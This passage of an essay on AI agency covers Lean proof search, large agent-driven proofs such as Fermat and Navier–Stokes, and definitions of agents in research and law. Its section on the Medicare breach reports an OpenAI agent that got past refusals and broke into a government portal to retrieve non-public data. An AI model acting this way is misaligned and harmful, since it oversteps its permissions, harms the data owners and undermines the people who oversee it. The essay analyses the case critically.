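An environment can forbid some moves and still let the system determine the result. If you play chess against yourself, you can't move a rook diagonally, but you can decide which side wins. A slot machine accepts every coin but gives you no control over the outcome. Adjusting to feedback means using its content to choose what to try next. A program that works through a fixed list of methods will eventually reach induction, but it would have tried the same methods in the same order whatever Lean returned. A better prover can use the fact that 0 + n won't simplify as a clue that n is the number to split into cases.

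| Test | Chess against an opponent | Proof search in Lean | Unchecked chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the domain refuse a move? | Yes, an illegal one | Yes, an invalid one | No |
| Is the result out of the system's hands? | Yes | Yes | The right answer is, but the next sentence isn't |
| Does the change persist? | Until the game ends | Yes, once the proof is saved | While the text remains available |
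| Does the system adjust? | If it responds to the opponent | If it uses Lean's replies | Sometimes |

In both chess and Lean, most of the effort goes into choosing well among the permitted moves. A terrible chess move is usually legal, and Lean accepts many valid steps that lead nowhere. A player finds out that a move was bad only from the opponent's reply, and a prover finds out that a step was useless only when it gets stuck.

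In proof search, the program that rejects attempts can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. A system that exploited such a bug would have changed what the software accepts without proving anything, so it would have acted on the software rather than in mathematics.

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering, can put any sentence after any other. A model can write that 17 × 24 is 418, and everything that follows may build on that number. The product is 408 whatever the model writes, and a second calculation can expose the mistake, as it did for the paralysed person's sum. But the model can ignore the conflict between the two answers, or explain it away, and continue writing.

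Unchecked reasoning is therefore between a daydream and a proof search. Miller argues that nothing contradicts a purely inner act, but this applies to the model only to the extent that it fails to check itself. If the model were connected to a calculator that stopped it after a wrong sum, its arithmetic would pass all four tests without any change to the model.

The robot arm does worse on these tests than the theorem prover, even though it has a body. Metal can resist its tool, the arm doesn't set the standard for a good weld, and the weld may last for decades, but the arm never adjusts. The thermostat passes if switching the heater on and off counts as adjusting. The tests can't rank agents by sophistication, and they won't satisfy someone who thinks agency requires a mind or a life at risk. They do establish that a system's dealings with a domain are more than an observer's convenient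 description.

### Does a proof change anything?

A critic could accept the tests and still object that mathematics gives a system nothing to act on. Moving a rook changes the board, but 0 + n = n was true before any system proved it. The objection is strongest on the platonist view that numbers exist outside time and independently of anyone's mind, because a proof can then reveal a mathematical fact but never change it.

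Formalists hold that mathematics consists of manipulating symbols by agreed rules, which makes proving a theorem look much more like playing a game. The prover produces a sequence of symbols that may never have existed before. But formalism gives only limited support to the idea that proving is a form of action, because the agreed rules already determine which sequences are possible. On this view too, the prover doesn't change which statements are provable.

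Both views still allow a proof to change which statements have recorded proofs and what other provers can do next. Similarly, the explorers who first reached the South Pole did not alter the pole, but getting there was an action because they moved and others could follow their route.

A large example is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents running its Claude model worked on the proof for 11 days in August 2026 and wrote 13 million lines of Lean code. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform the agents used, describes the platform as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Humans and AI agents can work on different branches at the same time. Once one agent had proved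 a statement, others could use it to prove harder ones.

The agents proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. The other 800 or so are equally true, but the final proof doesn't need them. Looking at changes to the tree lets us distinguish the two groups, while regarding proof only as revealing truths gives us no reason to treat them differently.

### From olympiad problems to the Navier–Stokes equations

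Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned to prove theorems by treating Lean as a game. The position is the list of goals still to be proved, and a move is a proof step. Training subtracted a point for every step, so the program's estimate of its future score was also an estimate of its distance from a finished proof. This makes Fields and Levin's idea of navigation fairly literal. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A second program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, but they took up to three days on a problem, while the pupils had two sessions of four and a half hours.

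AI systems have since moved from contests to research. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks, roughly, whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can speed up without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a flow can speed up without limit when a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin thread, and its core shrinks as it speeds up, in a way that keeps its energy finite.

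The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on this problem. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then needed 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it, so the strictest check came only at the end. During the search, the agents could run code and exchange messages, so any corrections presumably came from calculations and from one another. That is a better check than one model rereading its own reasoning, but a weaker one than Lean. The theorem prover in the test case is under much tighter control because it gets a verdict on every attempt.

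The length of a proof has also become less of an obstacle. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Mathematicians spent decades classifying them, and the proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024), one participant thought it hopeless to get people to put the proof into Lean because it was so long, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that agents at the company Axiom Math have since translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. If Lean rejected a step in such a work that experts had long accepted, that would be a very clear case of a domain disallowing a move.

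### How much of the goal-setting was human?

People chose the problem in all three cases. For AlphaProof, they also translated the olympiad questions into Lean before the program started. Newer systems can do this translation themselves. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that researchers give Axiom's prover a problem in ordinary language, and it writes both the Lean version and the proof.

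In OpenAI's account, staff steered the agents a good deal. They launched the project after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They assigned the agents every open Millennium problem and a few easier ones, and gave separate groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that called for a proof and those that called for a disproof. After nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it and gave them the new result. Later, staff used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these to the others. The group that found the proof had received insights in this way.

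A human research director does the same sort of thing, and we still regard the director's staff as acting. Within their instructions, the agents had to find the vortex and work out how enormous terms in the equations could cancel to leave a smooth force. As far as OpenAI's account shows, they didn't decide that the question was worth asking.

The wording of the goal also mattered. Scientific American pointed out that the proof solved the prize problem as written, but not the version many experts have in mind, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. (In November 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described a heavily AI-assisted proof for that case by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.) A system that pursues a stated goal by any permitted route may satisfy the wording without achieving what the people who wrote it intended, and they are the ones who can tell whether it has.

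In formalisation, humans also supply much of the argument, because the agents start from a published proof. The agents still decide how to fill its gaps and sometimes what to work on. Mehta quotes a member of Axiom's technical staff as saying that the team imposed only a partial hierarchy on the Stacks Project and that the agents "were finding tasks for themselves". AlphaProof went further on the hardest olympiad problems by generating large numbers of variations and training itself on them.

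van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, offers a test that fits this division of labour. A technology plays a passive part in research if a scientist uses it to intervene or observe, as with a microscope or a centrifuge. It plays an active part if it can intervene and observe by itself, even when somebody else's purpose governs the work as a whole. One of her examples is a program for quantum computers that detects errors and corrects them during the calculation, which researchers had so far tried only in simulations. A theorem prover meets the same standard when it tries a step and reads Lean's reply. This fits McCarthy's definition and Legg and Hutter's measure, neither of which requires an agent to choose its own goals, but it won't satisfy enactivists, for whom the source of the goal is the whole issue.

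### The Medicare breach

Program code is a conceptual domain much like mathematics, and a failed test gives a system the same kind of feedback as a rejected proof. But people also use code to open valves, pay salaries and admit people to buildings.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of public models and had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into the Medicare portal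 and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The direct harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. OpenAI told the government that the agent had created a small test file on the server but deleted nothing. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

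The effects on institutions were much larger. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and decided to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that by November the government had accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. One recommendation was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The federal police had opened no criminal investigation. In TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI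 bot breaches health system* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking."

The agent passes the four tests comfortably. The portal refused some of its requests, it couldn't control what the server sent back, it obtained data it could use in its next steps, and it adjusted. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that it had met clear blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which is very close to James's description of intelligence. A prover that looks for another way to prove a theorem after Lean rejects its attempt is doing what its designers hoped for.

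When Lean rejects a step, the step doesn't work, and any other route that Lean accepts is legitimate (bugs aside). The portal, however, refused a request for information that the agent had no permission to see, so getting round the block was wrong even though it was technically possible. In a formal domain, the rules that the software enforces are meant to be the same as the rules that people care about, so a system trained there has little chance to learn the difference between an obstacle and a prohibition. Institutions depend on that difference because many of their rules constrain only those who choose to follow them.

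### Closed and connected domains

A domain is closed if a system's outputs affect things outside the domain only when a person reads them and acts on them. If some outputs change machines, accounts or records elsewhere without anyone deciding on each change, the domain is connected.

Connecting a program to a live system increases its empowerment without making it any more intelligent. For example, a program might write an instruction to transfer $5,000 from one account to another. In a bank's training copy, the instruction changes two numbers in a file that is wiped at the end of the day. In the live system, the same instruction makes the payment, and the sender may be unable to pay the rent. The program may have had the same information and made the same calculation in both cases.

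OpenAI's agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem could read a cached version of the internet, and OpenAI states that it monitored and isolated them. A request to a cached page can't change the live page or retrieve anything from its server. If the agent researching Australian medical spending had worked only from such a cache, the same persistence would at worst have produced an incomplete report.

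A domain can be closed or connected whether it involves mathematics or software. Engineers already use computer-checked proofs to confirm that chip designs work, and researchers in France have used them to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. As long as a person reads the proof and decides what to do, the prover's domain stays closed. If a company instead installed new control software in its factories automatically whenever Lean accepted a proof that it was safe, an accepted proof would set machines in motion, and a bug in the checker could cause physical damage.

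A system can also have a connected domain without using the connection. The computer-using model could work on the same theorem as the theorem prover, send Lean the same steps and get the same replies. While it did so, nobody could tell the two apart by their effects. But if they got stuck, the prover could output only another attempted proof, while the computer-using model could also write to a mathematician, rent more computing power or look for a flaw in Lean.

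## Definitions used to measure and regulate AI agents

A theorem prover and a computer-using model can behave identically for hours and still pose very different risks. People who test or regulate AI systems therefore need definitions that consider what a system is connected to as well as what it can do. They also need to be able to apply these definitions without first settling what counts as acting.

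### Weak and strong agents

In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed two definitions of an agent. An agent in the weak sense is a computer system that runs without direct human intervention (autonomy), communicates with people or other agents (social ability), perceives its surroundings and responds to them in good time (reactivity), and takes the initiative in pursuing goals (pro-activeness). An agent in the strong sense also has states that we usually ascribe to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

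AI researchers mostly adopted the weak definition and concentrated on autonomy and goals, according to Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) in *Active Inference*. One likely reason is that it is easy to check whether a program runs unattended but hard to check whether it has obligations. The computer-using model is an agent in the weak sense. The thermostat isn't, because it communicates with nobody and takes no initiative. It is unclear whether the theorem prover qualifies, because it communicates only with a proof checker.

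Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" could become a "noise term". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that the word now causes confusion. Bent compares two papers from the same AI conference with "agents" in their titles. The agents in one paper are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other are programs that learn to play games such as hide and seek from rewards. A benchmark designed for one kind of agent may be of little use for evaluating the other.

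Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue adaptable goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. A thermostat fails the second requirement because it does not plan. A theorem prover can qualify because Bent counts abstract environments, such as spaces of theorems.

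Bent excludes simple chatbots, which have no lasting effect and no memory. The text-only model is harder to exclude, because it can follow a plan through a long conversation. Bent's requirements don't specify whether text counts as an effector, so it's unclear whether the model changes its environment.

### From a threshold to a profile

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoided setting a threshold. They listed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

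- *Underspecification*: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- *Directness of impact*: it affects the world without a human stepping in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: it behaves as if designed to achieve a measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it predicts far ahead.

Someone who writes a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and read them. A more agentic system could write the review given only the topic. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots run unattended for long periods but affect only the product they are making, and conclude that such robots have autonomy without agency.

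Chan and colleagues wrote the list partly as a forecast, to help people anticipate harms. In 2023 the public had seen few systems that made long chains of decisions in open-ended environments. Computer-using models now have all four characteristics, so the list no longer distinguishes between them very well.

Later work describes each system by a profile, a set of separate ratings. Chai and Railton rate seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, expecting outcomes, making decisions, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and a sponge larva both have low ratings, but the larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand may trace the same path, but it has none of the seven capacities.

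*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction. *Goal complexity* ranges from having no goal to generating new goals without limit. *Generality* ranges from performing no tasks to performing every human cognitive task. *Efficacy* depends on how much a system can change its environment and on what kind of environment it is.

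| Causal impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Operators can often reset a simulated environment. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its outputs or act on them. In a physical environment, it handles real objects without human help, and the results may be impossible to undo. AlphaGo, which can affect only a game of Go, scores 1 for efficacy, and a Waymo driverless car scores 4. If a proof checker counts as a simulated environment, the theorem prover can never score above 3, however good it becomes.

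The table has no obvious place for a live computer network. A program that orders a bank transfer needs no human intermediary, but it doesn't handle a physical object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3 because it worked mainly in a mediated environment but could also act more directly through a computer. A computer-using model in 2026 may act mainly in this more direct way. OpenAI's agent, for example, interacted with the Medicare server without a human intermediary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their table as initial guidance that needs refining, and it would be sensible to add a separate column for connected digital systems.

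### One model in three deployments

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the profile of a single model can vary greatly with its tools and surroundings. Suppose a company uses one strong language model in three ways. In the first, it only exchanges text with people. In the second, it operates a computer but has to ask before spending money. In the third, it drives a robot that unloads lorries and fills shelves in a warehouse. The robot works alone unless something goes wrong, and its software accepts only warehouse jobs. Reasonable ratings on their scales would be:

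| Deployment | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Operating a computer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Driving a warehouse robot | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

At an autonomy rating of 2, a person has to stay engaged. At 3, the system needs human input on critical decisions, and at 4, it can work alone in certain circumstances. For the text-only deployment, the first two ratings match those that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5, a much weaker model, because a better model without tools can still only answer messages.

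Goal complexity stays at 4 in all three settings because the model can break a large task into parts and balance them in each. Generality falls to 2 in the warehouse because the robot's software limits it to one family of tasks, just as a Waymo car only drives. Under the rule Dung applies to his own dimensions, the robot therefore doesn't have more agency overall than the computer-using model.

Some of these numbers are debatable. If the robot only tidied one room, its impact would be constrained and its efficacy would be 3, the same as that of a model that can reach computers all over the world. This again suggests that the table underrates digital connections.

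Since the model is the same in all three cases, a developer can't supply a complete profile for the model alone. Someone has to rate each deployment, and rate it again whenever the system gets a new tool. The rating also has to account for users, such as the office clerk who pastes in a text-only model's commands without reading them.

### Measuring agency in a maze

Wilson and colleagues wanted a number they could calculate instead of a rating that depends on judgement. They define agency by three criteria: a system acts on its own beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer can explain those actions by tracing them to its internal states. They build such agents using active inference, a theory from neurobiology in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to bring the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty.

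Wilson and colleagues measure an agent's agency by its empowerment, calculated from what the agent believes its actions will do. They test this in a small T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, with equal chances of either arrangement. A cue at the bottom of the T shows which arm has the cheese. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue, but it can't leave an arm once it enters. It takes two steps and plans only one step ahead.

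| Position | What the agent expects | Distinguishable actions | Empowerment | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Either arm brings cheese or a shock with equal chance; the cue brings a sign | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | Intermediate |
| Inside an arm | The same observation whatever it does | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | Zero |
| At the cue | Cheese in one arm, a shock in the other, the same sign if it stays | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits | High |

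At the start, going left and going right count as a single action because the agent expects the same mixture of results from both. Reading the cue gives the agent one bit of information, after which it expects different results from each, so they count as two actions. Knowledge can therefore increase the agent's control without any change to the maze.

Empowerment is less convincing as a measure of how much agency a system has. The scores belong to positions in the maze, and one agent can pass through all three in two moves. An agent that reads the cue and then collects the cheese ends up in an arm, where its empowerment is 0, so by this measure it has no agency when it succeeds.

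The result also depends on what counts as an observation. In a widely used software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, and there are 24 possible combinations of observations. Each action then leads to different observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Wilson and colleagues point this out and suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about.

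They also conclude that regulators can control a system with zero agency only through physical constraints, while a system with high agency calls for controls that work through its own preferences and norms. The maze doesn't support the second claim, because a locked door would stop the agent at the cue as effectively as it would stop any other. The claim is more plausible outside the maze, where a well-informed system may find a way around a barrier, but the evidence for that has to come from richer environments.

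### Kinds of agency

A profile measures how much agency a system has. Fourie instead asks what kind of agency it could have. Three distinctions (legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human) give eight combinations, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them.

| Who or what acts | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| An individual human | Conventional | Conventional |
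| A human collective, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| A non-human collective, such as a corporation | Conventional | Contested |
| A non-human individual, such as an animal or AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. It requires more than legal personhood, which is the status of being able to have rights or duties. A newborn, for example, has rights but can't sign a contract. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the conditions for moral agency.

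Large teams of AI agents are hard to classify in this scheme. A team of 10,000 programs is both collective and non-human, which puts it in the same row as a corporation. But a corporation has legal agency because the law grants it, and a group of programs doesn't acquire that status just by being a group.

### What the law covers

The best-known legal definitions describe AI systems in general. The European Union's AI Act closely follows the definition written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States has a definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and its standards agency, NIST, uses a similar one. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) quotes the OECD, EU and NIST definitions.

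| Text | Objectives | What the system does | What its outputs influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | "explicit or implicit" | Infers how to generate outputs | "physical or virtual environments" |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | "explicit or implicit" | Infers how to generate outputs | "physical or virtual environments" |
| US Act of 2020 | "human-defined" | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "real or virtual environments" |
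| NIST framework | "a given set" | Generates outputs such as predictions | "real or virtual environments" |

None of these definitions requires a body. The word "or" means that influencing a virtual environment is enough, so a program that works only on files or code can qualify. The text-only model qualifies too, since recommendations count as outputs. The theorem prover should also qualify, because a proof checker is a virtual environment on any ordinary reading.

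The difference between "physical" and "real" has little practical effect, but "physical" is the better word because "real or virtual" suggests that virtual events aren't real. A virtual event such as a bank transfer can cause someone to lose real money.

Whether a system qualifies depends more on other words in the definitions, such as "infer" and "objectives". The robot arm is powerful but infers nothing, so it falls outside the OECD and EU definitions. The thermostat probably does too, though someone could stretch NIST's word "decisions" to cover it. A goal that a model picked up in training and nobody wrote down fits "implicit objectives" more easily than "human-defined" ones.

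These definitions don't separate agents from other AI systems. Osmond and Jego examined eleven descriptions from laws, official guidance, an academic paper and a bank, and reported in March 2026 that there was no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The definitions in guidance documents conflict. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several smaller agents, and a European Commission report also describes it as a multi-agent system. New Zealand's guidance for businesses applies the term to any system that designs its own workflow and uses the available tools. A computer-using model that works without other agents is therefore agentic under New Zealand's definition but not under the Supervisor's.

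Osmond and Jego rightly object to counting agents. One model that can change a customer database may do more harm than a dozen that only message one another. Osmond and Jego would define agentic AI by its execution loop, in which software repeatedly runs the model's commands and returns the results, as it does for the computer-using model. They call it a fallacy to speak of "levels of autonomy", as the EU Act and NIST do, because a system either has such a loop or lacks one.

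But they also call a small, old model in such a loop "highly" agentic, which treats agency as a matter of degree. A loop that stops for approval after every command is much safer than one that runs unattended for a week. Lawmakers could use the loop to decide which systems a rule covers, and a profile to decide how strict the rule should be.

Osmond and Jego's point about responsibility is stronger. The EU Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Suppose a company takes a freely available model, adds a loop and lets it write to a live database. Most of the new risk comes from what the deployer did, and Osmond and Jego find no clear rule in the Act for dividing liability. The Act does treat a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, but this covers only some of these cases.

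### Do legal texts describe software as a human mind?

Osmond and Jego's most general criticism is that official texts attribute human thinking to software. The European Commission's report says agentic systems make "judgment calls", and guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales describes agents that reason, decide and learn. Osmond and Jego reply that a language model only predicts tokens, and that the developer's instructions, permissions and access controls determine what it can do. They fear that regulators will try to govern a machine's judgment, which in their view doesn't exist, and overlook the permissions that let it reach a database.

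Their advice to inspect permissions is sound whether or not machines have minds. Their objection to the vocabulary is weaker, because their own proposed definition describes a system that perceives context, plans and pursues goals. They presumably mean that the system performs these functions, and regulators can mean the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly do, noting that a robot may navigate a room and do complex tasks there without having beliefs like a person's.

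Permissions also don't fully determine behaviour. When a website refuses a request, one model may report the refusal while another with the same password and instructions looks for a way around it. A regulator who read only their permissions would expect both models to behave the same way.

Osmond and Jego say that deployed agents don't learn, because their connection strengths stay fixed and the surrounding software just copies old notes into new prompts. Many agents do work this way, but one that has saved a note on how to get past a failed login may behave differently later, so safety testers have good reason to test it again.

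### Does agency belong to single systems?

Timaite and Castelle (2025) make a more radical criticism, drawn from sociology and anthropology. In *Agents Without Agency*, they argue that agency is a status people give one another and can't be separated from holding someone accountable. They criticise Chan and colleagues for treating agency as a matter of degree, and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They think researchers should study when and why people treat something as an agent.

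In an experiment that Timaite and Castelle cite, some participants thought of ChatGPT as an agent after talking to it and others didn't. Some languages also mark such judgements in their grammar, using one form of the word for a boy who throws a rock and another for a boy who falls. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, or expect it to return a gift. They argue that if these questions sound absurd, the system isn't yet an agent in the social sense.

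They also have the political concern that a company might blame its "agent" for harm the company caused. Dai (2024) similarly argues in *Beyond Personhood* that, where ethics is at stake, we should view AI as the outcome of political processes rather than as an agent.

Chan and colleagues share the concern about blame but draw the opposite conclusion. They separate agency from responsibility, pointing out that a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee has agency. They add that people who think AI agency is impossible will fail to notice when they hand their own decisions to a machine.

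The social account explains why a system's power to act depends partly on how others treat its output, which a study of the model alone would miss. A line of text is a payment only because a bank treats it as one, and the bank can stop doing so without changing the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy rating already reflects this, because it depends on what people have connected a system to.

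Timaite and Castelle describe how California granted, and later revoked, permission for driverless cars. If agency were only a social status, however, a car would have stopped being an agent when it lost its permit, even though it could still steer around a cyclist as before. Status determines who must answer for an accident, but not what a machine can do. OpenAI's agent had no recognised standing with the Australian government when it broke into the Medicare portal, but it still retrieved the data.
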